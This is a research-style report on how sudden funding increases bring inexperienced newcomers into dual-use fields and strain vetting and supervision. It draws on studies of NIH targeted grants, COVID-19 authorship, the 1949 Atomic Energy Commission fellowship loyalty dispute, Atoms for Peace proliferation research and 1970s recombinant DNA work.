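# Rapid funding growth and the oversight of newcomers in dual-use AI research

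## Why sudden money brings in newcomers and strains oversight

Dual-use research is research meant to do good whose results, materials or tools could also cause serious harm, by misuse or by accident. Nuclear physics, much of virology and parts of computer science are examples. Governments and private donors sometimes increase such a field's budget very quickly, often after an attack, an epidemic or a technical breakthrough. American biodefence research grew this way after 2001, as did AI safety research between 2024 and 2026. A budget can double within a year, but the number of people who know the field's hazards from experience grows more slowly. The field relies on these people to train newcomers, inspect laboratories and judge whether a proposed experiment is too dangerous to fund.

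### Terms

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in *Dual-Use Research* (2016), calls biological research dual-use if its methods, materials or results could cause harm. US policy has long used the narrower term "dual use research of concern" for a small subset. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, gives the 2012 definition on its page *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*. The definition covers life-sciences research reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security.

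In biology, for example, a virologist might alter an influenza virus to learn which mutations would let it spread between mammals, so that health agencies can watch for those mutations in wild birds. The same knowledge would help someone who wanted to start an outbreak, and the altered virus could escape through a torn glove. In AI, an engineer might train a model to find security holes in software so that the maintainers can close them. A criminal with the same model would find the same holes, and the model could break into a real company's computers if it were tested on a badly isolated network.

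In this report, a newcomer is a person or organisation starting work in a dual-use field without experience of its particular hazards, however senior they are in another field. A professor of immunology who has never handled a live dangerous pathogen is a newcomer on her first day in a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3 or 4, the two strictest), while a technician who has worked there for ten years is not.

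Vetting means checking a person or organisation before they receive money, materials or access. For the influenza virologist, it might cover identity, training, past conduct and the state of the employer's laboratory. Project review assesses the proposed work, in this case whether anyone should make this virus at all, and under what precautions. Supervision starts when the work starts and consists of training, monitoring and further review. Doing one of these well does little to make up for doing another badly, because a trustworthy person can still propose a reckless experiment, and untrained staff can make mistakes even when the experiment is sensible.

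US rules for biology, set by several authorities, contain elements of all this. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, written for US legislators, describes NIH guidelines on safety practices for work with altered genetic material and a White House framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. For project review, the US government combined its dual-use rules into a single policy in 2024. It replaced that policy on 20 July 2026 with a Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, according to a notice from the University of South Alabama. One category in the new policy is "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function experiments, such as the influenza example, give an organism new or stronger abilities. The category describes the experiment, so a laboratory still has to check separately whether the experimenter is competent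 to run it.

### How money moves researchers

Relabelling is the quickest response to a new budget because a group only has to redescribe its existing work in the funder's terms and apply. Scientists also relabel their work when money shrinks. Anderson's *When Big Science Fails To Deliver, Researchers Invent New Strategies* describes how, in the early 1980s, falling oil prices threatened the budget for alternative energy, and Harold Furth, head of Princeton's plasma laboratory, began to promote his fusion programme as good basic research instead of the pursuit of a working reactor. Relabelling makes a field look larger than it is. It can also mislead a funder about a group's experience. A software-testing group that starts to call its work AI safety may be excellent at testing but not know how to safely store a model that writes malicious code.

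New grants work more slowly. A funder announces a topic and sets money aside, researchers decide whether the topic is close enough to their own work to justify applying, and the winners redirect part of their laboratory. Most of these grants also fund training places for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. These trainees have no established research programme to give up, so they are the easiest people to bring into a field and need the most supervision. It takes several years before any of them can supervise others.

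New organisations can grow fastest, because a company or charity founded with a large gift can hire a whole team in months. It may have no safety office and no staff who remember past accidents, and it will probably try to fill the gap by hiring veterans from established laboratories. Those laboratories then lose experienced people, and the total number of veterans stays the same. Funders also want these veterans for their review panels.

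### Evidence on who moves and how their work fares

The best measurements of what it costs to redirect scientists come from *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019). Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied the NIH's targeted calls, in which the agency sets aside roughly $2–3 million for projects on a narrow subject such as paediatric brain tumours or therapy for opioid abuse. He first compared applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated constraints on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

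Myers then looked at which scientists applied to each call, how much money was on offer, and how closely each scientist's earlier papers resembled the call. When a scientist passes up a large sum for an unfamiliar topic and competes for a smaller one on a more familiar topic, the choice gives some indication of how much money a change of topic would take. From many such choices, Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, a size of change that is common in his data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), used a different measure. In that version, a shift of one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in substance, required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract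 of Myers (2020), *The Elasticity of Science*, omits that figure but keeps the finding that switching costs are large.

Familiarity affected applications far more than money did. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the same research, being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on applications that being at the 80th percentile did.

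This is partly reassuring for a dual-use field, because grants of ordinary size mostly attract researchers from neighbouring topics. A funder who wants many more people than those topics contain must either pay a great deal or recruit people with no research programme to abandon. But Myers measured how close the subjects were, and a researcher from a closely related subject can still be unfamiliar with the hazard, like the immunologist in her first week of high containment. His applicants were also biomedical scientists seeking NIH money. A programmer who changes employer for a higher salary faces different obstacles, probably smaller ones.

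Myers also observed that grants pay for results, and that virtually no major funding agency pays scientists to adjust to a new field. A laboratory that enters a hazardous field on such a grant therefore learns the hazards while the funder expects it to produce papers. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* points to one alternative, capacity-building grants flexible enough to let researchers change course. However, it discusses these grants as a way to pursue promising new topics, not to improve safety.

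The COVID-19 pandemic produced by far the largest recorded movement of scientists into one subject. In *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021) found about 210,000 items on the disease, by 720,801 authors, in the publication database Scopus up to 1 August 2021. They assigned each author with at least five full papers to the subfield in which that person had published most. Authors from all 174 subfields of science had written on COVID-19. The proportion was highest in emergency and critical care medicine, at 37%, but 5,364 physicists and astronomers had also written on the disease. Twenty-eight per cent of authors published their COVID-19 work mainly outside the three subfields in which they had most often worked before. One was a specialist in solar cells who wrote on the epidemiology of infection among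 hospital staff.

In 2020 alone, 245,222 established authors published on COVID-19 for the first time. Among five other infectious diseases studied, the most newcomers in a single year was 17,968, for HIV/AIDS in 2016.

Ioannidis and his co-authors welcomed much of this but worried about "epistemic trespassing", meaning scientists answering medical questions without basic knowledge of the subject. They suspected that people who work with any sort of data feel able to analyse this data too. Their most useful point for the study of oversight is that flawed papers can pass peer review because the same newcomers also serve as reviewers. The flood of manuscripts also strained a pool of reviewers that was already too small, and research ethics committees carried an extra load. Growth this fast lowers the average expertise of a field's reviewers as well as its researchers.

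The study is limited as evidence about the effect of money. About $14 billion went directly to COVID-19 research, but the authors thought only that this funding may have been an additional attraction. The emergency and the ease of publishing surely drew many people who never received a grant. The team did not assess the quality of the papers but relied on other surveys, which had found a great deal of weak work. Most of these researchers worked with patients' records or published figures, so their mistakes could lead to wrong conclusions but could not release a virus.

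Many of the entrants left the subject, or at least research on it declined. In *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce*, Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues (2024) counted 1,978,612 COVID-19 authors by August 2024, but COVID-19's share of all scientific publications had fallen from a peak of 4.7% in September 2021 to 1.9% in July 2024. Together with the fading that Myers found among grant winners, this decline suggests that a surge of money or attention can leave a field training people for hazards they will soon have no reason to face again, and then training their replacements.

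Researchers who change field also tend to produce work with less impact. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), by Ryan Hill and colleagues, compared new papers and patents with their authors' previous output to see how reception varied with the distance between them. For papers, it measured distance by the journals that the old and new work cited. The data covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. The drop in impact was steep, appeared in every discipline and at every career stage, and has grown over time. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article from a foundation that supports unconventional research, reports that prospects worsened with the size of the move and that scientists who turned to COVID-19 faced the same penalty.

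Hill's team thought the penalty came more from the difficulty of the new field than from prejudice against unknown names. If reputation were the cause, younger scientists should lose little by moving, because they are hardly better known in their own field than outside it, yet they suffered the same penalty as older ones. Scientists who had moved also cited an unusual mix of literature for their new field, which suggests unfamiliarity. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the evaluator praised the data but thought the research under-explored the benefits of moving, and raised the timing of rewards and changing tastes among journals as other possible causes.

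Citations are a poor proxy for safety, since a paper that few people cite may come from a laboratory with an excellent safety record. The pivot penalty supports the more general claim that researchers lose some of their competence when they change fields. Competence with hazards may transfer better than other skills, because institutions can write safety routines down and teach them in courses, which they cannot do for good judgement about research questions. But it could also transfer worse, because a newcomer who does not recognise a near miss learns nothing from it, whereas a scientist whose paper fails hears about it from reviewers.

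### The case for newcomers

People working outside their field have produced some of the most important work in science. Brandon Ogbunu, quoted by FQxI, gives as examples Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*, a physicist's book on biology, and Charles Darwin's *The Origin of Species*. Famous successes prove little about the average newcomer, but systematic evidence also supports the value of outsiders.

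Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 3,076 small subfields of the life sciences that had each lost a leading scientist who was still active in them. The 452 scientists died between 1975 and 2003. The economists compared these subfields over time with 31,142 matched subfields whose leading scientists had lived. Papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, fully offsetting the collaborators' decline within five years. NIH grants followed the same pattern.

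Surprisingly, the additional authors were scientists from other fields rather than rivals already in the subfield. They drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars, while alive, had used their influence over money or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge them. Fewer outsiders came in after a star's death where the star's close collaborators still controlled grants or publication.

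These results conflict with Hill's less than they appear to. Hill measured the average fate of people who move, including those who moved for poor reasons. Azoulay's entrants chose to enter a subfield when it had room for them, and no funder had paid them to change direction. The rise in their numbers was also modest, at 8.6%, which leaves most of a field's working knowledge in place, unlike a doubling. Azoulay and his co-authors warn against applying their findings to sciences organised differently from the life sciences. Myers, however, provides some support from a setting where money did attract entrants. He concludes in his paper's published abstract that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue the grants.

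Azoulay's work implies that the people best able to recognise a dangerous proposal often have the most to lose from a good one by an outsider. This complicates oversight, because when a panel of veterans turns away an unfamiliar applicant, it can be hard for observers to tell whether the panel is preventing an accident or protecting a reputation. This is a reason to make checks specific. A reviewer can ask whether an applicant has handled a particular pathogen, or can keep a particular model isolated, without asking whether the applicant belongs to the field. Newcomers may also improve safety by questioning habits that veterans no longer notice, although none of these studies tested that.

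### Headcount and inexperience

Growth raises the number of accidents in two ways. The calculation below uses hypothetical figures to show each one separately.

If a field with N members today has grown at a yearly rate g and nobody has left, it had N/(1+g)² members two years ago. Newcomers who joined in those two years therefore make up a share of 1 − 1/(1+g)², and there are (1+g)² − 1 of them for each earlier member. At 25% growth, newcomers make up 36% of the field, or 0.56 for each earlier member. At 100% growth, they make up 75%, or three for each earlier member.

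If a field has 100 veterans, each with a 1% chance of causing an incident in a given year, it can expect one incident a year. If the field doubles twice, it will have 400 members. It can then expect four incidents a year if the 300 newcomers are as careful as the veterans. If each newcomer is twice as likely as a veteran to cause an incident, it can expect seven a year, six of them caused by newcomers.

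| Yearly growth | Share who joined in the last two years | Newcomers per veteran | Expected incidents a year, newcomers equally careful | Expected incidents a year, newcomers twice as accident-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.21 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 36% | 0.56 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 56% | 1.25 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 75% | 3.00 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Of the six additional incidents at 100% growth, three come from the larger headcount and three from newcomers' inexperience. The split is even at every rate of growth because newcomers are assumed to be twice as accident-prone as veterans. If they were only 1.5 times as accident-prone, headcount would account for two thirds of the increase. Training that made every newcomer as careful as a veteran would reduce the total from seven incidents to four. To get back to one, the field would have to make the work safer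 for everyone or grow less.

Training also takes up veterans' time. If every newcomer needs half a day of a veteran's attention each week, supervision takes about 6% of the veterans' working week at 25% growth and 30% at 100% growth, not counting time for review panels or experiments. A field under that pressure is likely to give each newcomer less supervision, and the newcomers' accident rate then depends on how fast the field grows as well as on their inexperience.

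The model assumes that nobody leaves, so it understates the share of newcomers in real fields. If a tenth of the people leave each year and the field still doubles annually, only 81 of the original 100 remain among the 400 people present after two years, with almost four newcomers for each of them. The model also overstates the problem in one respect, because some newcomers come from a related hazardous field and already have the right habits. Finally, it counts all incidents equally, although a single bad one in dual-use research can outweigh all the others.

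The two effects are hard to tell apart in practice because incidents are few. If incidents occur independently, a field that averages four a year will have seven or more in about one year out of nine by chance. Seven incidents in the second year of a boom would therefore be weak evidence that the newcomers were careless.

### Four questions for any expansion

Accidents become more common as a field grows, even when everyone in it is equally careful, so a rise in their number does not by itself show that newcomers are at fault. Four questions help establish what happened in a particular case.

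The entrants' earlier experience of the hazard matters more than their job titles or degrees. It also matters whether they were individuals joining an experienced laboratory or whole organisations starting from nothing.

The checks made before newcomers receive money, materials or access may miss the relevant risk. A funder may examine the proposal closely but barely check the applicant, or may run a criminal-records check on someone whose real weakness is that he has never worn a respirator.

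Oversight depends partly on who supervises newcomers after they enter the field and how many others each supervisor is responsible for. In a field with three newcomers for each veteran, requiring every newcomer to have an experienced mentor does little unless mentors also have time to supervise them.

Inexperience is only one possible cause of harm. A broken filter can injure a veteran as easily as a beginner, and a person who intends harm may be the most experienced in the building. Blaming inexperience would require evidence that newcomers have more accidents per person than veterans who did the same work with the same equipment. That comparison requires the number of people in each group as well as the number of accidents.

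## Nuclear science fellowships and Atoms for Peace

In 1948 the US Atomic Energy Commission could make more radioactive material than American scientists knew how to use. The Commission, a civilian agency, had taken over the wartime atomic bomb project at the start of 1947. Its reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced radioisotopes, radioactive forms of chemical elements. Doctors used them to find and treat disease, and biologists used them to follow chemicals through living tissue. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, reports that Oak Ridge had filled almost 2,000 orders by the end of 1947. When Paul Aebersold, who ran the service, reviewed it the following spring, he found that the reactor could meet all demand for several years and that cost deterred few people. The greatest obstacle was a shortage of scientists and technicians trained to use the materials.

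Experienced people had also been leaving. Robert Bacher, a physicist and former member of the Commission, told Congress that resignations at the end of the war had left the agency critically short of trained staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949), which reported his testimony, put the Commission's 1948 staff turnover at 36.9%, compared with 33.3% for the federal government and 54.8% for manufacturing. The figure covers all employees, not just those who understood radiation, so it only roughly indicates how fast the agency was losing expertise.

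### The fellowships

Early in 1947, the Commission's medical advisers asked for a training programme. In January 1948 the Commission announced 180 fellowships in biology and medicine, costing about $1 million in the first year. Thirty were for postdoctoral research. The other 150 were for doctoral students and people training as technicians in industrial safety or health physics (protecting people from radiation). The scheme therefore trained some of the staff who would look after other newcomers' safety, which research grants seldom do.

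An almost identical plan for the physical sciences followed in February. Physics Today's *Fellowships* (1948) reported that the Commission named 44 research fellows at 24 institutions that summer, and that many of the fellows were in the physical sciences. Awards ranged from $1,600 for doctoral students to $3,000 for postdoctoral researchers. Hewlett and Duncan write that the early response to the biomedical scheme disappointed the Commission's advisers, but that the fellowships soon became popular with scientists.

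The National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, chose the fellows as it usually did, by their scientific ability and promise. By law, anyone who needed secret atomic information had to pass an investigation by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The Commission did not require this of the other fellows because it limited what they could study. In August 1948 it lifted restrictions on most of the physical and biological sciences but kept them on nuclear fission, weapons and the heaviest elements, so that no one could do unclassified work on uranium or plutonium. This crude form of project review kept people who had not been investigated away from sensitive subjects, without any inquiry into their opinions.

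The Commission added supervision to unclassified university projects by obtaining a security clearance for the scientist in charge and expecting that person to steer colleagues away from secret areas. This protected secrets, but whether it also made anyone safer around radiation depended on the scientist.

### Hans Freistadt

The Commission first considered the question of Communist fellows in June 1948, when it learned that an applicant had been a member of the Communist Party. David Lilienthal, the chairman, wanted to approve the grant and explain the reasons publicly. Three of the other commissioners agreed. The fourth, Lewis Strauss, had missed the meeting and objected when he read the minutes. He thought the Commission was paying to educate possible future employees and should find out whether it could employ them before it spent the money. Fellowships were also limited, and someone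 who could never get a clearance would take a place from someone who could.

The Commission's lawyers found that it had no legal duty to investigate people without access to secrets. In October the Commission explained its policy to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who had asked about it in July. It added that it had assigned one applicant, whose background was doubtful, to a hospital, where no security question could arise.

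The dispute became public in May 1949 over Hans Freistadt, a 23-year-old Austrian-born naturalised citizen. He taught physics part-time at the University of North Carolina and was an open member of the Communist Party. Time reported that he had received $1,600 to study general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which has no practical bearing on bombs or reactors. *Molehill to Mountain*, a later article on the affair, dates the award to 1948. The Harvard Crimson's *Communist Grad Student Freistadt Fired from UNC Teaching Position* reported that three physics professors had recommended him. One was Nathan Rosen, a former collaborator of Einstein who was well qualified to judge a student of relativity.

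At a hearing, a congressman asked Lilienthal whether he would keep a Communist in school at the government's expense. According to Time, Lilienthal answered, "I would." Freistadt still lost both his fellowship and his teaching post, though nobody had shown that he was a poor physicist or had seen secret information. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the National Research Council at first spoke of finding another way to honour the grant but later refused to support him in any form.

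### The missing uranium

During the same hearings, a newspaper revealed that uranium had disappeared from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Staff had noticed on 7 February that a bottle containing about 289 grams was missing from a storage vault. Hewlett and Duncan describe the delays that followed. The Commission's security officer at Argonne heard a week later. The Chicago office assumed that someone had mislaid the bottle or emptied it in with other material, and assigned a technician to find it. It did not notify Washington until 21 March, and waited another week before asking the FBI to investigate. The chairman of the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy learned of the loss 79 days after staff discovered it.

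The Commission eventually recovered all but about four grams from laboratory waste, and the bottle turned up in a waste pile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FBI found no evidence of espionage. The losses came from ordinary laboratory work, and an established organisation was slow to report them. Checks on employees' loyalty could not have prevented either problem, but better records of the vault's contents and a deadline for reporting losses would have helped.

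The uranium was much closer to a real hazard than the Freistadt case, which was also before Congress that month, but it affected the fellowships mainly by weakening the Commission's defence of them. Lilienthal had to admit to a Senate subcommittee that his agency had been too slow to call the FBI, while the same senators were questioning him about Freistadt. Joseph O'Mahoney, the subcommittee's chairman, then proposed writing a loyalty requirement for fellows into the law that funded the Commission.

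### The argument over investigating every fellow

O'Mahoney's first draft would have let the Attorney General reject a fellow. The version that the Senate passed by voice vote on 2 August, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1949), left the decision to the Commission. It barred payment to any fellow who advocated the violent overthrow of the government or belonged to an organisation that did. It also barred payment to anyone whom the Commission had reasonable grounds to think disloyal after an FBI investigation of the person's character, associations and loyalty. The rule applied to fellows in every field and set no test of skill or training.

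The Federation, which lobbied against the measure, divided those who supported it into three groups. Some senators believed, wrongly, that fellows in open research could reach atomic secrets. Others thought it cheaper to investigate people before educating them than afterwards. The largest group held that the government should never pay to educate a person of doubtful loyalty, even if that person posed no danger. Evidence about risk could not rebut this last view, which was about how public money should be spent.

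The argument from economy, which Strauss also made, depends on how many fellows would later need a clearance. The Commission hoped that some would come to work for it, but a government panel estimated that at most 15% of scientists, even in the most relevant fields, would take part in atomic energy programmes. Robert Oppenheimer cited this estimate. He had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs and now chaired the Commission's scientific advisers. Many of the scientists who did take part would do unclassified work. Most of the fellows investigated would therefore never apply for a secret job. Anyone who did apply would be investigated then, and at worst the government would have wasted a stipend.

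In *A Letter to Senator McMahon*, Oppenheimer (1949) also wrote that the check could at best show whether someone sympathised with Communists at a particular time. It revealed little about whether a student of twenty would be loyal at thirty. He added that the main peaceful use of atomic energy depended on artificial radioactivity, which Frédéric Joliot, a Communist, had discovered with his wife, whom Oppenheimer described as a sympathiser.

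Joliot's career shows that political loyalty and scientific competence do not always go together, but loyalty can still matter. Klaus Fuchs, an excellent physicist with access to the wartime bomb project, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. A government has reason to ask about both loyalty and competence when people handle secrets, but investigating the loyalty of a student of relativity protects very little. If she worked with a strong radioactive source, the useful questions would be whether she could measure her dose and knew what to do after a spill, and an FBI agent would not find that out by interviewing her neighbours. Background checks on pathogen researchers and today's nationality and research-security checks have the same limitation.

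Opponents also expected the investigations to drive people away. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, feared for the morale of young scientists and thought the FBI would find very few whose loyalty was in doubt. Some members of the Federation predicted that the most brilliant students would avoid the fellowships and leave research to the cautious and unimaginative. These opponents already disliked the measure, and they offered no survey of students to support their predictions.

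### The National Research Council withdraws

The Council tried to compromise. On 24 May 1949 its executive board voted to oppose any restriction beyond a loyalty oath and a signed statement that the fellow was not a Communist. By July the Council and Lilienthal had accepted both requirements for every fellow. The physicist Leo Szilard attacked the concession in the issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that printed Oppenheimer's letter. He argued that if it was reasonable to demand a statement, it would soon seem reasonable to disbelieve it and investigate everyone. Congress required investigations within months, although Hewlett and Duncan's account suggests that O'Mahoney's subcommittee was determined to impose controls anyway.

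After the rule became law, the National Academy of Sciences recommended that the Council stop running the scheme. Physics Today's *Institute Doings* reports that the Academy thought the restriction had greatly reduced the programme's value and gravely doubted whether continuing was in the national interest. After talks with the Commission, the Council kept a much smaller role. It would renew existing doctoral fellowships but award no new ones, and would give postdoctoral fellowships only to people whose work required secret information, who needed an investigation anyway.

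The settlement resolved the Council's objection by removing most of the open research from the Council's part of the fellowship programme. The scheme had been designed to spread knowledge of atomic energy through universities and hospitals, but the Council's new postdoctoral fellowships were now for people inside the secret programme.

In February 1950 the Commission tried to fill the gap by announcing new doctoral fellowships. Institutions in four regions would administer them, and the choice of research subjects would be narrower. The Commission's advisers on biology and medicine regretted the loss of a national scheme and passed a motion asking for its return, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Monthly Status and Progress Reports* (1950). The same report describes separate fellowships for health physicists, who would take courses for credit at Vanderbilt University or the University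 of Rochester, in cooperation with the national laboratories at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven. These fellowships placed newcomers beside people who handled radiation every day, and probably did more for safety than any of the loyalty rules.

### Did the number of fellows fall?

The published figures do not show a collapse. The Commission supported 343 fellows in the academic year 1951–52, according to Physics Today's *AEC Fellows for 1951–52* (1952). Three hundred were doctoral students, 87 of them in physics. They worked at seventy American institutions and seven abroad. The Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies had taken over the administration. The total is much higher than the 44 fellows named in the summer of 1948, but those 44 came from a single announcement in the scheme's first months. A fair comparison would need the total for 1949–50, the last year before the change, which the published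 notices do not give.

Even a complete count of fellows would be weak evidence about deterrence, because the number of awards depends on the budget. If a scheme has 300 places and applications fall from 1,200 to 600, it can still fill every place, and the loss will appear only in the quality of those chosen. More useful figures would be the number of applications per place before and after the rule, and the number of candidates who withdrew when they learned of the investigation.

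The programme later shrank. *AEC‐Sponsored Research* (1951), in the October issue of Physics Today, carried a heading announcing a reduction, and the scheme's final report, *Atomic Energy Commission predoctoral and postdoctoral fellowships*, covers the period up to 30 September 1953. In the mid-1950s Charles Dunham, speaking for the Commission's Division of Biology and Medicine, told the commissioners that losing the fellowships had been a severe blow to the division's efforts to encourage study in the field. He blamed administrative problems caused by having to certify applicants' loyalty.

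Dunham's testimony is the best evidence that the rule did lasting damage, because he had seen its effects and worked for the agency that had to apply it. But he was also arguing about his division's budget, and money may have played a part. In 1949 a Senate committee had recommended cuts to the Commission's work in biology, medicine and physical research. His explanation also differs from the prediction of Fermi and the Federation, who expected young scientists to stay away. The documented losses were the organisation that had chosen the fellows and, if Dunham was right, the Commission's ability to run the scheme at all.

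### Training foreign scientists

By 1955, six years after the Freistadt affair, the United States was paying to teach nuclear engineering to foreigners. President Eisenhower had proposed to the United Nations in December 1953 that the nuclear powers share the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and his programme became known as Atoms for Peace. A 1954 law allowed the government to agree to supply other countries with research reactors, fuel and training. In March 1955 Argonne, the laboratory where the uranium had been misplaced, opened an International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering. Its first class had a few dozen students from about twenty countries.

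The school taught unclassified reactor technology, including how to design and run a research reactor and how to work safely with radioactive materials. The United States kept weapon design and uranium enrichment secret. As with the fellowships, it relied on a division between open and secret subjects, and that division also changed. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, governments published much of the chemistry for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. A country can use this process to recycle fuel or to obtain material for a bomb.

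India's case shows why it was hard to keep peaceful and military nuclear work separate. Indian scientists trained in the United States under the programme, and Canada supplied a research reactor for which the United States provided heavy water, which some reactors need to run. India used plutonium from that reactor in the nuclear explosive it tested in 1974. None of this required anyone to deceive a teacher or steal a document. An engineer could come to Argonne with peaceful intentions, learn the work and go home to a government that later wanted a bomb. Investigating the engineer could not have predicted the government's decision. The United States therefore relied mainly on promises between governments and on inspections, which apply to a country's reactors and fuel but cannot undo what its scientists have learned.

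### Civilian help and weapons programmes

Political scientists have since asked whether India was typical. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. After adjusting for other influences such as wealth and military conflict, he found that countries that had received more help were more likely to begin a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a military threat. He argues that leaders are more tempted to seek a bomb because civilian help makes it cheaper and success more likely, partly by training people.

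Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), a study of technical assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology. Countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps for making, using and processing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons after 1972. The agency also assists with medicine and farming, so the type of training seems to matter as well as the amount. Matthew Kroenig, who studied what he calls sensitive assistance, such as help with producing bomb material, also attributes the danger to a narrow class of technology.

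The most obvious objection is that cause and effect may run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, and the data will then show a country that received help and later sought weapons. Statistical adjustments correct for this only as far as researchers can measure what governments wanted. Nicholas Miller raised a different objection in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes increase technical ability but also attract foreign scrutiny and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because it depends on imported fuel and equipment.

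Miller counted countries with power programmes, while Fuhrmann counted agreements to provide help, so both could be right. Weapons programmes are also rare, so any estimate is sensitive to how a researcher classifies a few countries, and even a large proportional increase can leave the risk small. For illustration, if 2 in 1,000 countries without help started a weapons programme in a given year and help tripled that rate, 6 in 1,000 countries with help would start one.

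None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of training people from that of supplying reactors and fuel, which usually came under the same agreements. They therefore offer stronger support for care over which technologies a government shares than for restrictions on foreign students. The association Brown and Kaplow found was with help on the fuel cycle, and a funder can limit such help by reviewing a course's content without investigating every applicant.

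## Tumour viruses and recombinant DNA in the 1970s

Around 1970, American biochemists and molecular biologists began to work with viruses that cause tumours in animals, and some of them soon learned to join genes from unrelated species. The Atomic Energy Commission had barred fellows from sensitive subjects unless the FBI had investigated them, but cancer virology had no such barrier. Scientists who had published work on a virus customarily sent samples to colleagues who asked, and a biochemist could then grow the virus on an open bench.

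### Cancer money and the move to animal viruses

The National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, launched its Special Virus Cancer Program in 1964 to look for viruses that cause human cancer. The programme's first budget was $10 million, according to *Special Virus-Cancer Program*, an article from its eighth year. In fiscal year 1972 the programme spent $42 million on 131 contracts. That year the NIH spent $120 million on 2,000 virology grants, about $58 million of it on cancer-related studies. The 1972 figures come from a review led by Norton Zinder, a microbiologist at Rockefeller University, which The Cancer Letter reported in March 1974 in *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*.

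President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The Cancer Letter later printed figures from Benno Schmidt, who chaired the President's Cancer Panel, showing how spending on all cancer research had grown.

| Fiscal year | Federal spending on cancer research | Research grants alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $180 million | $72 million |
| 1971 | $232 million | $89 million |
| 1972 | $378 million | $120 million |
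| 1973 | $432 million | $160 million |
| 1974 | $589 million | $217.7 million |

The 1974 total includes money that the administration had withheld in 1973 and released after court rulings, so part of the last increase comes from that delay. Prices also rose by about a quarter over the four years, but research grants still more than doubled in real terms.

Grants probably brought in more newcomers than contracts did. The average contract in the virus programme was worth about $320,000, compared with $60,000 for an NIH virology grant, and Zinder's committee complained that the contracts reached only a small fraction of the relevant scientists. Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own contracts. Zinder's committee wanted to end every contract within three years, open the programme to competition and supply viruses and cells to outsiders on merit. The recommendations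 listed in The Cancer Letter would have made the field easier to enter, but they did not include checking whether a recipient could handle a virus safely.

Biochemists also had scientific reasons to study tumour viruses. Viruses carry genes into animal cells, which made them useful for studying how genes work in higher organisms. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, spent a sabbatical in a virology laboratory in the late 1960s and applied to the American Cancer Society, a charity, for a grant in 1970, more than a year before the Act. *Between mice and sheep*, a history of biotechnology in Edinburgh, attributes the "mass migration" of molecular biologists to higher organisms to what they expected from the new genetic techniques. The historian Doogab Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that funding for animal virus research had been growing since the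 late 1960s and that the Act accelerated the research. Cancer money therefore seems to have enlarged a movement that had already begun for scientific reasons, though the budgets do not show how many biochemists joined it.

### What contemporaries said about training

Zinder recalled in a 1975 interview that most of the first people to work with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) "had very little microbiological training" and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves, let alone the public (quoted in Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, similarly wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that many molecular biologists had received only rudimentary instruction in handling pathogens and cared more about staying ahead of competitors.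 Trained microbiologists scrubbed the bench and their hands after spilling a drop, but these molecular biologists handled viruses on open tables and sucked up cultures by mouth through a glass tube plugged with cotton.

Berg knew that he and his colleagues were among the newcomers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he knew that biochemists tended to see viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' precautions.

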